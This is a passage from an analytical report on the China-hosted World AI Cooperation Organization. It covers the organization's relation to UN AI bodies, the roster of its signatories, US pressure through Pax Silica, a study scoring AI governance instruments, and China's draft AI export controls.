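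Diplomats' time is also limited. In a small country, one official may handle AI along with telecommunications and cybercrime, and preparing for a WAICO Council meeting leaves that official less time for the UN consultations. The Assembly already relies on voluntary donations to bring delegates from developing countries to the Dialogue.

So far, WAICO has shown little sign of drawing governments away from the UN. Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva the week before the Shanghai signing, and the 2027 Dialogue will be in May, well before a July conference. But WAICO has not yet taken up much of its members' time, so this argument can't be properly tested until its Council and working groups start to meet.

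The remaining premise is that China will have outsized influence because it is the host and by far the strongest AI power among the signatories. The UN limits each nationality to two of the Panel's 40 seats, but no comparable limit on WAICO's staff appears in the summaries of its agreement.

Host countries often have extra influence, as the United States does at the UN in New York. China's influence inside WAICO does not by itself make the organization a rival to the UN, but WAICO would become one if China used it to agree on positions that members then defended together in the General Assembly. WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's membership, enough to block a consensus but far from enough to win a vote. China already coordinates with the much larger Group of 77, so WAICO might not add much to China's voting strength.

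### Evidence that would decide between them

A cooperation agreement with the UN would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence that WAICO complements the UN, because such agreements are easy to sign and often contain little of substance. WAICO's handling of technical standards would be better evidence. WAICO will strengthen the existing system if its working groups send their drafts to the ITU and ISO, but it will compete with that system if the Council adopts its own standards and members write them into procurement rules, whatever its officials say about the UN.

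China's spending would also help show whether WAICO complements the UN, as claimed. China could pay into the UN's planned Global Fund as well as WAICO, and WAICO could share courses with the UN network or open them to non-members. If Chinese support for the UN projects shrank as WAICO grew, the claim would be hard to defend. Judging this would require several years of budgets, and WAICO would have to publish its own.

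In the consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue, WAICO's members will have to say which subjects they want the UN to handle. They could back the common methods for testing frontier models that Guterres has asked for, and offer to train the testers through WAICO. They could also argue that WAICO should now handle standards and capacity building, which would leave the UN with less to do.

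## Who joined, who stayed out, and the dispute over China's influence

Most of WAICO's members are developing countries, and none of the 37 identified members belongs to the G7, the European Union or the OECD. SESEC lists them by region, counting Russia as Asian. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 19 August that 38 countries had signed, but the thirty-eighth is still unidentified.

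| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
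| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of the 27 EU members signed, nor did the United States, Japan, India, Britain, Canada, Australia or South Korea. Seven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have the money to build large data centers, did not sign either. India is the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that China and Russia lead, that did not sign.

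SESEC also repeats an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. This is too high. The UN's 2025 population estimates for those countries add up to about 3.3 billion people (1.4 billion of them in China), or 40 percent of the world's 8.2 billion. The members' share of the world's land, excluding Antarctica, is also closer to two-fifths than to half. If India had joined, the population share would have been 58 percent.

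### What members want from it

Kazakhstan's reasons for joining are the easiest to trace. President Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will improve the wider economy and become an export industry, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense and security institute. Kazakhstan needs foreign suppliers because it does not make the chips or the most capable models, and it also wants a say in the rules.

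Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for developing countries to get broader access to advanced models and computing power, Caixin Global reported. WAICO's announced priorities do not include computing power.

The motives of Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil are harder to establish. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named the officials who signed for Pakistan and Indonesia but did not say what their governments hoped to gain. Pakistan is one of China's closest partners and had little reason to refuse. Indonesia may have wanted more of the training that China already offers in its region. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "has been making inroads with Southeast Asian countries" in capacity building, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

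### Washington asks its partners to choose

The United States launched its own non-binding partnership, Pax Silica, in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. Members get access to shared investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. RUSI found that it was the only one of 25 Pax Silica signatories that also belonged to WAICO.

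In August Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department warned that membership in Pax Silica might be incompatible with joining rival initiatives. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the letter was meant for 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the State Department wrote. The draft does not name China, but an American official made clear that China was the target, telling Reuters that countries could not be in both camps. China replied that forcing countries to choose would hold back global progress, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

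*Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that by 9 November the letter had not been sent and Kazakhstan had not commented on it. An unsent draft is weak evidence of what Washington will do. But Washington has a stronger tool in export licenses. Kazakhstan had to wait for one before it could launch its first national supercomputer, and it plans a data center with 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's newest. Washington also has a reason not to push too hard, since Kazakhstan has large reserves of the minerals that chipmakers need.

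Japan, India and the EU's members have plausible reasons for staying out. Japan belongs to Pax Silica, so it would face the same complaint as Kazakhstan if it joined. India has a long border dispute with China and competes with it to speak for developing countries. EU governments already have a binding AI law that heavily emphasizes rights. These explanations are inferences from the governments' wider policies, not from anything they said about WAICO.

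### Open membership and the values test

WAICO says its membership is open, according to SESEC, meaning any sovereign state can join without first showing that it shares the other members' political commitments. SESEC does not describe the admission procedure, so existing members might still have to approve new members.

WAICO is usually contrasted with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an OECD-hosted body that Canada, France and other mostly rich countries launched in 2020. GPAI's founders committed themselves to developing AI in line with human rights and their "shared democratic values". Belarus would presumably fail this values test, but it became a founding member of WAICO by signing.

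GPAI's members already agree on a good deal, which makes common guidelines easier to write, but much of the world is outside the group. WAICO can bring together countries as different as Iran, Brazil, Vietnam and Senegal, though their differences will make common rules harder to write.

### A study that places WAICO among its rivals

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure this difference in June, a month before the signing. They compared fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions using public documents. For each one they gave a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasizes a principle, and combined five of the marks into an index:

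orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also gave each case up to five points for formalization, one each for a budget, a secretariat, voting rules, a published charter and a clearly defined membership. These are seven of the fifteen results.

| Instrument or institution | Who can join | Orientation | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
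| BRICS statement on AI (2025) | Club members | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| GPAI | States that pass a values test | −1.0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues list only the totals. WAICO's total would fit marks of 1 each for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and 0 for rights: (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2. This combination is plausible because China's Action Plan names safety among its principles. Only one combination fits the EU AI Act's total: 0 each for sovereignty, development and openness, and 1 each for rights and safety.

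Three principles raise the score and two lower it, so scores can range from −2 to +3, with a midpoint of +0.5. The UN bodies' score of 0 therefore leans slightly towards rights and safety, although Guey and colleagues describe them as near the center.

Guey and colleagues' main conclusion is that no existing organization combines open membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. The only other case they found in that position is China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organization. This conclusion depends on a small difference in scores. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all states and scores +1.0, half a point below the Chinese initiative. Changing one mark by half a point could close that gap, and they acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent coders would agree.

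Another reason for caution is that the team scored WAICO from a proposal but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts, and governments tend to promise more in proposals than they later accept in treaties. Four of the five authors also work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and researchers elsewhere might have scored China's stated intentions more skeptically. That does not make the scores wrong, and anyone can check them because the team published its data.

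The formalization score is already out of date. WAICO now has a signed charter and a list of signatories, so it would get at least 2. It might get 4, the same as GPAI, if a coder accepted a Secretariat and decision procedures that exist only on paper.

### Checking the predictions against the members

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO, and the evidence so far supports all of them. They expected most members to be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, which is clearly true of the 37 members. They expected no political condition on membership, and SESEC's account of the agreement mentions none. They also expected little overlap with GPAI, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

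The last result, that three of WAICO's 37 members are also in GPAI, is well below what chance would produce. GPAI has had 44 member countries since it combined with the OECD's AI program in 2024, so a random selection of 37 of the UN's 193 states would include about eight of them. The other two predictions were safer, since China had already said that any willing government could join and that the organization was for the Global South.

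Guey and colleagues interpret the pattern as the formation of a second pole in AI governance, built around sovereignty and development instead of rights and safety. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia don't fit well with the stronger claim that countries themselves divide into two camps. All three accepted GPAI's language on human rights and democracy and then signed a treaty with China, Russia and Iran. Brazil fits especially poorly because it is a large democracy that also hosted the 2025 summit where BRICS leaders issued their statement on AI. That statement has the same orientation score as WAICO, so Brazil was comfortable with both sets of ideas before WAICO existed.

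A weaker version of the claim still holds, in which the organizations differ sharply but countries join whichever ones are useful. GPAI members can join other bodies, so Brazil gives up very little by belonging to both GPAI and WAICO. This makes Washington's draft letter more important. If the United States penalized countries for joining WAICO, the division between organizations could become a division between countries.

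### Do members depend on Chinese technology?

The main criticism of WAICO is that its open membership helps China spread its technology and then its rules. Critics argue that most members depend on Chinese AI and will therefore come to adopt Chinese standards, so every new member extends Beijing's influence, even if WAICO cannot order anyone to do anything. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

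Most members depend on foreign AI, but the supplier is often American. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers, for example, run on Nvidia chips, and its teachers use OpenAI licenses. Developers built its two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that Meta had published. Kazakhstan has also partnered with the Chinese company 01.AI on another national model, AlemLLM.

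Alekeyev, a Kazakh commentator, argues that this mix gives his country room to choose. He draws on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, in which powerful states set the options but weaker ones still decide among them. Kazakhstan is a fairly favorable example, however, because it has minerals and energy to bargain with. Laos and Togo have less to offer, and American sanctions and export controls leave Russia, Iran and Cuba with far fewer suppliers. The premise that members have little choice is strong for those countries but much weaker for Kazakhstan or Brazil.

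### Does dependence lead to Chinese standards?

This could happen without any pressure from Beijing. If a ministry's engineers have trained only on Chinese systems, they will probably write the next tender around features they know. Suppliers then build to that tender, and switching to other systems becomes expensive. WAICO could speed this up by recommending a Chinese testing method to all its members, since RCC's functions include harmonizing technical standards.

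China responds that it shares technology without political conditions. China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute contrasts open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download, with American export controls, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Beijing also defends what it calls digital sovereignty. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July, it wrote that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology, as Stanciuc reported.

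Open weights address part of the worry well, because a country that has downloaded a model can change it and keep using it even if relations with China break down. They do less to address the worry about habits and tenders. The institute also gives critics some support by saying that WAICO will coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and on the transparency of algorithms. It would then matter a great deal who writes the first drafts of those rules. Official accounts of WAICO's priorities do not go that far.

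Kazakhstan's experience suggests that a country can use another country's technology without accepting its rules. Kazakhstan relies heavily on American models but passed its own AI law, which makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labeling synthetic content. Alekeyev writes that Kazakhstan now has to negotiate with American companies over this requirement. A government could presumably treat Chinese suppliers the same way. But this example only partly answers the critics, because passing a law is easier than replacing a technical standard that schools, hospitals and tax offices have built their systems on.

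Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an African AI center at a Kenyan university, sees WAICO as an addition to existing channels. His university and Fudan University both belong to a UN-supported network for AI capacity building, and he expects that connection to speed up the work, according to CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026). A country with several sources of training is less likely to adopt one supplier's habits. However, Wafula spoke as a guest at the Shanghai conference, and Fudan's AI governance center selected the remarks from a Chinese state broadcaster's reports, so the collection was unlikely to include skeptics.

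### Who benefits from openness?

A large membership clearly gives China potential customers for its companies, a friendlier audience for its ideas and the prestige of hosting. Whether these gains come at the members' expense is an open question.

A November commentary in China's *Economic Daily* said that China builds a stage for others, while some countries, which it did not name, build "digital high walls" and exclusive technology circles. It argued that WAICO gives developing countries an institutional channel into AI governance. Guey and colleagues make a similar point in less flattering terms, describing WAICO as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries could agree on a position and take it to larger forums. Armin Grunwald, who directs the German parliament's office of technology assessment, told CGTN that he saw a "huge opportunity" to return to a more cooperative approach.

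A wide membership also makes WAICO much harder for China to control than an organization made up only of close partners such as Laos and Belarus would have been. If each country has one vote, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can oppose a Chinese proposal. Their economies are also large enough for them to ignore recommendations they dislike. The critics are right that openness benefits China, but it can benefit the other members too. The claim that it harms them depends on the premise about standards, which nobody can yet test.

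### Shared models and China's draft export controls

China has promised to share AI, but by August Beijing was already considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

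Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to run a Chinese model on its own servers so that patient records stay in the country. If the developer has already released the weights, the ministry can download them regardless of the new rules. If the model is closed and on the restricted list, the developer would need a license to install it in Nairobi. The ministry could still use the model online, but it would have to send the records to someone else's servers, and the supplier could cut off the service. The draft fits poorly with digital sovereignty because it is strictest about the form of access that gives a country the most control.

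The draft undercuts the claim that Chinese technology comes without conditions. Even before China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Some control is defensible, since the risk of biological weapons is a good reason to keep certain models from spreading. The United States also restricts AI exports.

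The exemption protects models that Chinese companies have already released, which are useful to WAICO's members now, but it does not oblige any company to release its next model. If the best Chinese models become closed, members without large data centers or money for licenses will have to use older ones, unless Beijing gives them easier terms.
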